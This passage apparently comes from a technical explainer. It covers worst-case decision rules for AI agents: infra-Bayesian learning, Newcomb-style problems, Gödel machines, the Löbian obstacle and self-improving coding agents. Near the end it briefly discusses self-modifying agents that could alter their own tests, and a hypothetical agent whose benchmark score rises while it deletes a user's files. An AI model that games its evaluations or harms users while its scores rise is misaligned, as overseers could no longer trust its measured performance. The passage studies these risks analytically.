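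These guarantees still require the class to contain at least one informative true model. The agent must also know the reward function, and each episode must start afresh, so no mistake can do permanent damage. The algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a similar bound.

### The first implementation

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind. It handles only small problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. The agent stores just the corners of its set of a-measures, because the minimum always occurs at a corner and the update creates no new ones. As a check, they gave it a single a-measure and tested it on four two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly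 chooses between two slot machines with unknown odds, and its results exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent.

In another bandit, the chance of a reward is between 0.3 and 0.7 on arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 on arm 2. Both chances can change at every step, perhaps because of an adversary. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees a chance of at least 0.4. Its regret is at most 0.3 per step, which happens when the chance is 0.4 on arm 2 and 0.7 on arm 1. A Bayesian whose prior favours arm 1 can have a regret of 0.5 per step, if it pulls arm 1 when the chance is 0.3 there and 0.8 on arm 2.

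This is a weak test of infra-Bayesianism, because Aryal and colleagues gave the Bayesian agents priors that were certain of one corner of the allowed range. They acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2. They do show that a Bayesian must add a prior to the stated ranges, and that some priors lead to the wrong arm.

The infra-Bayesian agent's regret also grows linearly here, to as much as 300 after 1,000 steps, because it never switches arms, whatever it observes. Aryal and colleagues measure this regret against an agent that knows the true odds. Appel and Kosoy's theorems use a different benchmark, so the result is compatible with them. Measured against the guaranteed 0.4 per step, the infra-Bayesian agent has no regret.

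Their other main experiment does involve learning. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is also either safe or risky, and in a risky world the arm that pays more often sometimes gives −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm pays more often, but not to whether the world is risky.

They compared it with two kinds of Bayesian agent. A greedy Bayesian always takes the action with the highest expected reward. One that uses Thompson sampling draws a model at random according to its credences and acts as if that model were true. The worlds were risky with a probability of either 99% or 1%.

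| Worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly risky | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| Mostly risky | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| Mostly risky | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| Mostly risky | Thompson sampling | 99% | 0.075 | 28.8 |
| Mostly risky | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.645 | 595.2 |
| Mostly safe | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.000 | 39.6 |
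| Mostly safe | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.015 | 0.40 |
| Mostly safe | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.015 | 1.60 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but only as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret is about 100 times the greedy Bayesian's because it keeps avoiding the better arm.

A Bayesian agent's prior doesn't have to be very accurate to avoid the disaster. The reported regrets are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. Once the agent knows which arm gives a reward more often, that arm has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10α, where α is the agent's credence that the world is risky. The other arm has an expected reward of 0.3, so the agent chooses it whenever α is above 4%. The agents that failed started with α at 1%. A designer who is unsure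 about the risk could choose an even prior and get cautious behaviour without a worst-case rule.

### Newcomb's problem

Kosoy and Appel also want their theory to cover worlds where something predicts the agent's actions. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and another containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

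Causal decision theory considers only what a choice can bring about. Since the closed box is already full or empty, the theory recommends taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about the prediction and recommends taking only the closed box. Agents that take only the closed box usually leave with $1 million.

Kosoy treats this as a special case of the modelling problem. If something in the environment can predict the agent, the agent can't predict it in full detail. The agent can instead use a hypothesis that allows the predictor to make any prediction, but the agent then needs a way to represent that the prediction will be correct.

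Kosoy and Appel do this with the "Nirvana trick", which assigns infinite utility to any history where the agent's action contradicts the prediction.

| Action | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Because wrong predictions have infinite utility, they are never the worst case, so the agent effectively ignores them and takes one box. Without this trick, the worst cases would be $0 for one box and $1,000 for both, and the agent would take both. The infinite utility never conflicts with what the agent sees, because a perfect predictor is never wrong. In a later version of the theory, a wrong prediction leads to an empty set of distributions, representing an impossible event. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so the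 infinite utility follows from the mathematics.

Aryal and colleagues implemented a version of Newcomb's problem with prizes of $1 and $10 and a fallible predictor. If the predictor is correct with probability α, the expected payoff in dollars is 10α for taking one box and 11 − 10α for taking both, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. Their agent chose correctly on both sides of that threshold. It had the prize values and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the experiment tested how it evaluates policies, not whether it could learn that it was facing a predictor.

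A reader of one introduction to the theory objected that this is just evidential reasoning that gives no credence to worlds where the predictor is wrong. The author agreed that the two coincide in Newcomb's problem, but said that they differ in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $1 million if the agent would have paid on heads.

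Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $100 = $499,950. An evidential agent that has seen heads compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses to pay. The infra-Bayesian agent's offset still includes the $500,000 in expected value that a paying policy earns from tails, so it pays.

That answers the objection, but the difference comes from evaluating whole policies, not from assuming the worst. A Bayesian that knew how the predictor worked and chose its policy before the toss would also pay. Kosoy has agreed that an agent assuming the best case would behave the same way in Newcomb's problem if wrong predictions had a utility of minus infinity. Infra-Bayesianism's distinctive contribution is a formal way to plan around a predictor that the agent can't fully model.

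The trick doesn't work in every problem of this kind. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second one only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. An agent that would do this must still consider the case where the predictor expects otherwise and leaves the box empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so its actions never contradict the prediction and the infinite utility never applies. The worst case for this policy therefore includes an empty box, even though an accurate predictor would fill it.

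Kosoy and Appel exclude such cases with a condition called pseudocausality, which requires that what happens not depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has no chance of arising. Kosoy suggests using this condition to test whether a decision problem is fair. Adding a little noise also restores the desired behaviour. If the box is sometimes full by accident, any wrong prediction has some chance of leading to infinite utility, so it can't be the worst case.

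### How much do the hypotheses have to cover?

A critic of the original posts pointed out that an agent without a full list of possibilities can't identify the true worst case either, only the worst among the hypotheses it considers. Worst cases can also be extreme. A person might have a fatal stroke in the next few seconds, but people don't plan their days around that possibility.

Kosoy replied that the agent assumes the worst only about what it can't learn. For example, one of its hypotheses can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis is true and plan accordingly. Kosoy also argues that the theory needs a weaker assumption than a computable Bayesian prior does, because the universe needs only some simple, easily computed properties that an agent can exploit, even if the universe as a whole is neither simple nor easy to compute.

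This answers the stroke example well, but it doesn't fully answer the point about the list. The agent always has a true hypothesis available, since "anything might happen" is never false, but that hypothesis guarantees nothing useful. The agent's performance depends on having true hypotheses that are also informative.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* examines how informative such guarantees have to be, using an example based on square-free numbers. These numbers are not divisible by any perfect square above 1, and they make up about 61% of all whole numbers. Suppose the agent observes a 1 at every square-free step and a 0 at the rest, and loses 10 points for each 1 and 1 point for each wrong action. Its policy is flawed because it takes the wrong action for as long as this exact sequence continues.

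If the agent's only hypothesis doesn't constrain any of the bits, the worst case is a 1 at every step, where the agent loses 10 per step. On the square-free sequence it loses about 7.1 per step, including the loss from its wrong actions. These wrong actions therefore don't affect the worst case, and the policy can still have no regret.

We now add the hypothesis that the bit is 0 at every step divisible by 4 or 9, which is true of the sequence but far from a complete description. The most 1s this hypothesis allows would give a loss of about 6.7 per step. The square-free sequence is now the worse case, because the policy's wrong actions bring the loss there to 7.1. The flaw therefore causes regret, and a policy that learns this hypothesis can't have it. A partial description was enough to rule out the flaw, whereas a Bayesian agent would have needed a model that made the sequence reasonably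 probable.

But the description has to account for most of the agent's good luck. The same post describes an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand and assumes the worst about everything else. If the weather improves and it finds a coin in its pocket, it is doing better than an adversary would have allowed. Its regret bound then doesn't constrain what it does next, so it might touch the stove.

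One proposed remedy is to add hypotheses that limit the average harm from everything unrelated to the stove. But it is hard to choose the period to average over. Longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will eventually violate any limit over a fixed number of steps. A limit over the agent's whole life would depend on its discount factor, and the theory's definition of learning doesn't allow that dependence. The post concludes that the guarantees are still fairly weak, though better than the classical ones.

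### Traps and the exchange with Cohen

Infra-Bayesianism doesn't solve the problem of irreversible mistakes. An agent that must choose blindly between permanent success and permanent failure still can't be sure of low regret. The "trap" in Aryal and colleagues' bandit isn't permanent, because the agent can choose again after losing 1,000.

Michael Cohen, whose pessimistic agent also plans for the worst model, commented on the original posts that he and Kosoy seemed to have very similar ideas. Kosoy disagreed after reading some of the paper. Cohen's agent uses pessimism to avoid traps and assumes that the truth is among its hypotheses, whereas infra-Bayesianism drops that assumption and leaves traps aside. Cohen agreed that the results were very different, but still thought the two approaches choose actions in similar ways. Kosoy agreed that it might be possible to merge them.

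Cohen and Hutter's agent ignores differences in prior weight among the models it keeps, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent always weights its hypotheses but doesn't weight the possibilities within each one. The infra-Bayesian agent also has no mentor, and no theorem shows that it will avoid causing an unprecedented disaster. A merged agent would depend on a mentor's advice being useful even when neither agent's model of the world is complete, a case that Cohen and Hutter's proofs don't cover.

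### Why assume the worst within a hypothesis?

Kosoy uses the minimum mainly because it gives a guarantee. If a class of hypotheses is learnable and one of them is true, a patient agent will eventually get at least the utility that the true hypothesis guarantees. Assuming the best case gives no such lower limit.

Kosoy has also considered a rule that mixes the two:

t × (worst expected utility in the set) + (1 − t) × (best expected utility in the set)

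This is Hurwicz's rule applied to a set of distributions. Kosoy shows that an agent can make the same choice with a pure worst-case rule by changing the set. The agent starts with the action that Hurwicz's rule recommends and finds the distribution in the set under which that action does best. It then replaces each distribution in the set with a mixture that gives the original a weight of t and this favourable distribution a weight of 1 − t.

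For example, suppose the gamble's chance of winning is between 0.3 and 0.9, and t is ½. Under the mixed rule, the gamble is worth ½ × 30 + ½ × 90 = 60, so the agent prefers it to the safe 40. The favourable distribution gives a 0.9 chance of winning, so the new set runs from 0.6 to 0.9. In the worst case over this set, the gamble is also worth 60.

The method works because the recommended action has the same value in the new set as it had under the mixed rule. No other action's value can increase, since the favourable distribution may not be the best one for that action, so no other action can rank above the recommended one.

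If the original hypotheses favour simplicity, Kosoy expects the new ones to favour it too, as long as the utility function is simple and t isn't too small. As t approaches 0, the set shrinks to a single distribution and the agent becomes an ordinary Bayesian. A complicated utility function can heavily bias the new prior.

The result makes the worst-case rule more general than it first appears, because a designer who wants a less pessimistic agent can keep the rule and narrow the set of probabilities. But the new set depends on the agent's goals as well as its evidence. Two agents with the same evidence and different utility functions could need different sets, so the narrower range from 0.6 to 0.9 isn't an estimate of how often the gamble pays.

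## What changes when a proof-based agent must improve its worst case?

The agents described so far choose actions by calculating or estimating the value of each one. A proof-based agent instead keeps its current program until it has proved that another would be better. "Better" can mean higher average utility or higher minimum utility, and the choice affects which changes the agent can prove are improvements and whether those changes are worth making.

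### How the Gödel machine works

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. One is a problem solver that interacts with the environment, and it can be any existing method, even a poor one. The other searches for a proof that some rewrite of the machine's software would be useful. A rewrite can replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

The search starts from axioms that describe:

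- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- the initial software
- rewards and costs, including the cost of computation
- whatever the designers know about the environment
- the rules of arithmetic and probability
- the utility function.

The machine can hold a complete description of its own software without circularity, because a program can contain instructions for printing itself.

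The searcher tests proof techniques, which are short programs that write proofs. In the simplest case, each extra bit of length halves a technique's share of the search time. If a 20-bit technique needs 1,000 steps to produce a useful proof, the search takes up to about two billion steps to find it. This overhead factor of two million stays the same however hard the proof is, which is why Schmidhuber calls the search optimal in order of complexity. The machine may later prove that a faster searcher is worth installing.

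The search ends when it proves a target theorem:

u(switch to the new program at time t) > u(keep running the current program at time t)

Time t is slightly in the future, because checking the proof and switching take time. A relaxed version replaces ">" with "≥", so the machine rewrites itself once it has proved that doing so won't make things worse.

The default utility is the expected sum of rewards from now until the end of the machine's life. Schmidhuber mentions two alternatives, worst-case future performance and reward per unit of time, but doesn't develop either. "Worst case" could mean the worst outcome or the worst model.

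### What the optimality theorem promises

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", in the sense that switching now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find something else. This follows because keeping the current program means continuing the search, so the value of keeping it already includes every rewrite the machine might find later. A target theorem therefore compares the new program with those later rewrites as well as with the current program.

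This argument does not depend on what u measures. It works for expected reward, worst-case reward, or the number of zeros in the machine's memory, as long as the axioms can define the quantity.

It also guarantees very little. The machine may never find a rewrite, and there may be a much better program that its search would never reach. Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. If one of them is the false claim that a lever gives the maximum reward forever, the machine can prove that it should press the lever for the rest of its lifetime.

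A worst-model utility can make an agent abandon its own plans, as in the urn example. A Gödel machine with this utility would compare a rewrite with what its current program will actually do, which includes swapping its ticket. A rewrite that disabled swapping would therefore guarantee more than keeping the current program. If the machine could prove this, it would adopt the rewrite and keep to its original plan.

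### Three meanings of a proved improvement

In Schmidhuber's formula, the expectation is under an unknown distribution μ from a set M, which contains every distribution that the designers' knowledge allows. Write V(switch, μ) and V(stay, μ) for the expected utility of the two options under μ. A proof of improvement could then establish any of three claims:

- Every model: V(switch, μ) > V(stay, μ) for every μ in M.
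- Lowest value: min V(switch, μ) > min V(stay, μ), with each minimum over M.
- Average: Σ w(μ) · V(switch, μ) > Σ w(μ) · V(stay, μ), for a stated prior w.

If M is finite, the every-model claim implies the other two, whatever the prior. Neither of the others implies anything else on the list.

The every-model claim fits the formula most naturally, since a proof about an unknown μ must hold for every possible μ. One of Schmidhuber's sample theorems has this form and states that a certain input will arrive with probability above 99.8% under every μ in M. But he also allows the axioms to specify a single prior, such as the Speed Prior, which gives little weight to environments that take a lot of computation. The average would then be the natural test.

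For illustration, suppose M has two models. Staying is worth 10 under the first and 2 under the second, while switching is worth 5 and 3.

| Test | Stay | Switch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model | 10 and 2 | 5 and 3 | No rewrite |
| Lowest value | 2 | 3 | Rewrite |
| Average, equal weights | 6 | 4 | No rewrite |

A rewrite that reduces the average by a third passes the lowest-value test. It would pass the average test too only if the first model's weight were below one sixth.

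In a second example, suppose one model gives a utility of 0 whatever the machine does. Under the other model, staying is worth 10, a good rewrite 12 and a harmful one 1.

| Test | Good rewrite | Harmful rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest value, strict (>) | Rejects | Rejects |
| Lowest value, relaxed (≥) | Accepts | Accepts |
| Every model, strict | Rejects | Rejects |
| Every model, relaxed | Accepts | Rejects |
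| Average, equal weights | Accepts | Rejects |

The lowest value is 0 for every program, so the strict test never allows a rewrite and the relaxed test allows any rewrite. A machine using the relaxed test would adopt the first program its search reached. A rule for choosing among plans with equal worst cases would help, as would the relaxed every-model test.

This case isn't far-fetched, because Schmidhuber suggests that M could contain every computable distribution, which, like AIXI's list, includes one that always pays 0.

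Schmidhuber's axioms account for the resources that computation uses, which can make things worse. If running the search lowers utility by 1 unit in total, staying is worth 9 and −1 under the two models. A program that does nothing is worth 0 under both, so its lowest value is higher. A machine using the strict lowest-value test could therefore prove that it should switch itself off.

### Which claims are easier to prove?

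The easiest improvements to prove are those that help in every run. Suppose a new subroutine always returns the same answer as the old one but takes half as long. Schmidhuber points out that the machine can prove the change is worth making without calculating the expected utility of either version. The change passes all three tests under natural assumptions about the value of time.

Program verification routinely proves claims about every run of a program, whatever its input. AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) describes a verified program that learns a simple kind of machine, a finite automaton, by asking questions about it. The researchers wrote the core proofs, and an AI coding agent added others, including proofs that the program's final answer is correct and as small as possible. The proof checker Lean verified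 them all. People still have to check that each theorem matches what they meant. For a Gödel machine, this includes checking that the "worst case" in the axioms covers the cases that matter.

A proof about the average has to use a prior and numerical bounds tight enough to separate the two options. A proof about the lowest value can be simpler, because it needs different evidence for each option. In the first illustration, the machine has to prove that switching is worth at least 3 under both models, but it only has to prove that staying is worth at most 2 under one of them. The proof can leave out how well staying does under the other model, which makes it easier but can also let a harmful rewrite pass.

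Hardware errors can make the worst-outcome objective unusable for choosing rewrites, even though it seems the simplest objective because it depends only on which outcomes are possible. Schmidhuber notes that real hardware makes errors and that a realistic machine should allow for them. If errors can ruin any program, every program has the same worst outcome, so the strict test rejects every rewrite. The worst-model objective avoids this by averaging over hardware errors within each model.

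*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that proofs about the environment depend on an arbitrary prior, so they are no more reliable than statistical calculations. A proof about the lowest value across the set of environments M needs no prior, but it assumes that M contains the true environment. If it doesn't, the guarantee may be false even if a computer has checked the proof.

### Improvements that no proof can reach

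Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The statement that a rewrite is useful may be one of them. Another limit is Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide, for all programs, whether what they compute has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do.

Schmidhuber replies that these results concern infinite collections of cases, while a real machine faces a limited number of events in a limited life. He also gives an example where a proof is easy. Suppose the machine's first problem solver is AIXItl, which begins with an enormous setup phase, and the axioms imply that pressing a lever always gives the maximum reward. A short proof then shows that the machine should skip the setup and press the lever.

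*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a more direct limit. No procedure that always finishes can accept every proposed change that improves a program and reject every change that doesn't. The proof uses a proposed program whose behaviour depends on the procedure's decision. For example, the program might work badly if the procedure accepts it and well otherwise, so either decision is wrong. The same limit applies to randomised procedures with a bounded error rate.

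A Gödel machine with sound axioms accepts only improvements, but it misses some. Measuring improvement by the worst case wouldn't avoid this, because a program can also make its worst case depend on the machine's decision. Limiting the problem does help. *The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that if there are finitely many proposals and each evaluation has a fixed limit, a procedure can check them all and judge the limited score correctly.

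### Can the machine trust its successor?

Most useful rewrites would leave the machine able to rewrite itself again. To approve one, the machine must show that the new version's later decisions will be good, although it can't predict each of them. If both versions use the same axioms, the machine can't use the obvious argument that the new version will act only on proofs and that whatever it proves will be true. This limit follows from a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, and researchers call it the Löbian obstacle.

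By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if this statement is provable here, then it is true" also proves the statement itself. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) applies this to an agent that takes a new action only after proving it at least as good as a fallback. If the agent's axioms let it trust all such proofs by its successor, they also prove that every action is at least as good as the fallback, so the agent would approve anything. With ordinary axioms, it can't approve even a successor that is obviously safe.

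An agent that trusts its later versions too much can fail to act. For example, an agent whose only goal is that someone presses a button, no matter when, may reason that it can wait because its next version will either press the button or have proof that a later version will. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. An agent with ordinary axioms can't complete this argument, so it presses the button straight away.

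Gödel machines have a further difficulty, because their alternative to switching is to continue as a Gödel machine. To prove that switching is strictly better, the machine must prove a limit on how well continuing would do. But it can't prove that its own axioms are consistent, and inconsistent axioms prove everything. So it can't rule out that continuing might lead it, by luck, to "prove" that it should install the best possible program.

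Taking a minimum over models doesn't remove this difficulty, since the machine still needs an upper limit, under at least one model, on the value of staying. A deadline can provide one. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a robot has an empty fridge at 8 pm and the shops close at 8:30. If it searches for proofs past closing time, no later program can buy food that night. A worst-model machine would need such a deadline in only one model, as long as leaving now guaranteed it more than the resulting limit in every model.

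The obstacle has partial solutions. The simplest uses a sequence of systems in which each can prove that the one below is trustworthy. An agent that starts at level 7 can approve a successor at level 6, but after seven rewrites it runs out of levels. Fallenstein found another sequence in which each system can prove that the next one up is trustworthy, so the rewrites never have to stop. These proofs cover only statements that a condition holds at every time, and a program must be able to check the condition at any given time.

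Safety guarantees over all runs fit this form naturally. For example, "the agent never destroys the world" can have this form, but "someone eventually presses the button" doesn't, because no amount of waiting shows that it is false. Fallenstein and Soares show that discounted expected utility can also fit if a program can compute it. The proof has to compare the two options over every finite period and assume that everything after that period in the successor's future goes as well as possible. With γ = ½ and at most 1 unit of utility per step, everything after step 10 is worth at most about 0.001, so this assumption soon makes little difference.

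Other proposals change what the agent may do or how it reasons. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests restricting which parts of its own code a machine can rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief also face the obstacle, and proposes weaker logics that avoid it.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. It sketches a proof that an expected-utility agent that chooses its entire policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, if its utility depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy with self-modification, there is one without it that behaves the same and so has the same value. This step doesn't use averaging, so it would also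 work for a worst-model agent that chose its policy once. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because a realistic agent can't work out every future decision in advance, and the hard part is trusting the ones it hasn't worked out. Fallenstein and Soares also warn that one earlier attempt to use probabilities ran into the button paradox.

### Attempts to build one

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011) began work on an actual machine in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*. Two years later, Steunebrink described the progress to Muehlhauser (2013) in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. He had built Sleight, a system in which running programs can inspect and change their own code and internal state, with about 50 million opportunities to do so per second on a desktop computer. He considered that part of the problem solved. The next step was to formally describe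 the system's workings inside a program it was running, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible hurdle. He also wanted to see how well existing theorem provers would work, because they usually assume that what they reason about does not change, and here it would include the running prover itself.

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) approached the problem through program verification. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* adds a form of "if this is provable, then it is true" to the theorem prover HOL4. This requires an extra axiom about very large infinite sets, which can't be proved in standard mathematics. The paper also extends the method so that a prover can use it repeatedly to verify a system that replaces itself while always keeping some safety property. A property that must always hold is a worst-case requirement, and it is easier to state than a comparison of expected utilities.

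In his talk *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, Kumar considered building an agent that rewrites itself into a provably safe successor in Botworld, a simple simulated world of robots. He thought it looked possible but estimated it would take 4 person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into the tools it would need.

### Testing instead of proving

Recent self-improving systems mostly replace the proof with a test. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system in which a coding agent edits its own code. The language model that powers the agent doesn't change. At each step, the system picks an agent from an archive, usually one with a high score and few descendants. That agent studies its test results and writes a modified version of itself. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can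 still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included better tools for editing files and making several attempts, then choosing the best.

The archive also keeps agents that score worse than their parents. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent included two such drops, so a rule that kept only measured improvements would have ended that line before it reached this agent. The machine can't change the rules for managing the archive and selecting parents, whereas a Gödel machine can rewrite everything.

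*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports higher scores from later systems, including 78.3% on a 60-task version of SWE-bench, though differences in tasks and language models make the scores hard to compare. It also describes AIDE², which keeps a rewrite only after an evaluation hidden from the agent. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes the Huxley Gödel Machine, which estimates how good an agent's descendants will be, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which improves its evaluators along with its agents.

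Tests can mistake luck for improvement, particularly when a system runs many of them. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the probability that a system ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement. The designer chooses a total error probability δ, and the kth test may use up to

δ / [k(k + 1)]

These shares add up to at most δ, however many tests there are. With δ = 5%, the first test can have a 2.5% chance of a false acceptance and the tenth about 0.05%.

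Gathering the evidence can take thousands of comparisons. For one simple test, Wu and colleagues calculate how many are enough to detect an improvement of a given size. If the true improvement is 5 percentage points and the designer wants a 90% chance of accepting it, about 9,500 comparisons are enough for the first test and about 14,700 for the tenth. For an improvement of 1 point, these numbers are 25 times as large. In an experiment with a numerical program, a system that instead adopted changes after a quick check on eight tasks made at least one non-improving change in 76.5% of runs.

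The statistical guarantee is weaker than Schmidhuber's because it covers the average score on a fixed distribution of tasks, not the machine's entire future. It also holds only if the machine cannot alter the test.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, finds that self-improvement has worked best where checking is most reliable. Formal proof checkers are the most reliable but cover the fewest tasks, while AI models that judge other models' work cover more tasks less reliably. The survey presents this as a general pattern, not a measured law.

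These benchmark scores are averages that count each solved task equally, so they measure expected utility under one distribution of tasks. Suppose a change lets the agent solve 20 new tasks out of 200 but makes it delete the user's files on another task that the old version solved. The score still rises by 9.5 percentage points. Zhang and Hu's team warns that if benchmarks leave out properties such as safety, repeated self-modification could make the resulting problems worse.

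An agent could test for something closer to the worst-model objective by scoring each type of task separately and accepting a change only if the lowest average rises. This could matter in practice, because when the Darwin Gödel Machine trained only on Python tasks, the resulting agent was slightly better at Python but worse at other languages than one trained on all the languages.

Testing can't establish an agent's worst outcome. If an agent completes 200 independent tests without a disaster, its chance of a disaster on each task could still be as high as 1.5%, with 95% confidence. Two million clean tests would lower that limit to about 1.5 in a million, but a worst-outcome agent would treat both chances the same. It would need a proof to rule the disaster out, and the proof would do so only if its axioms were true.
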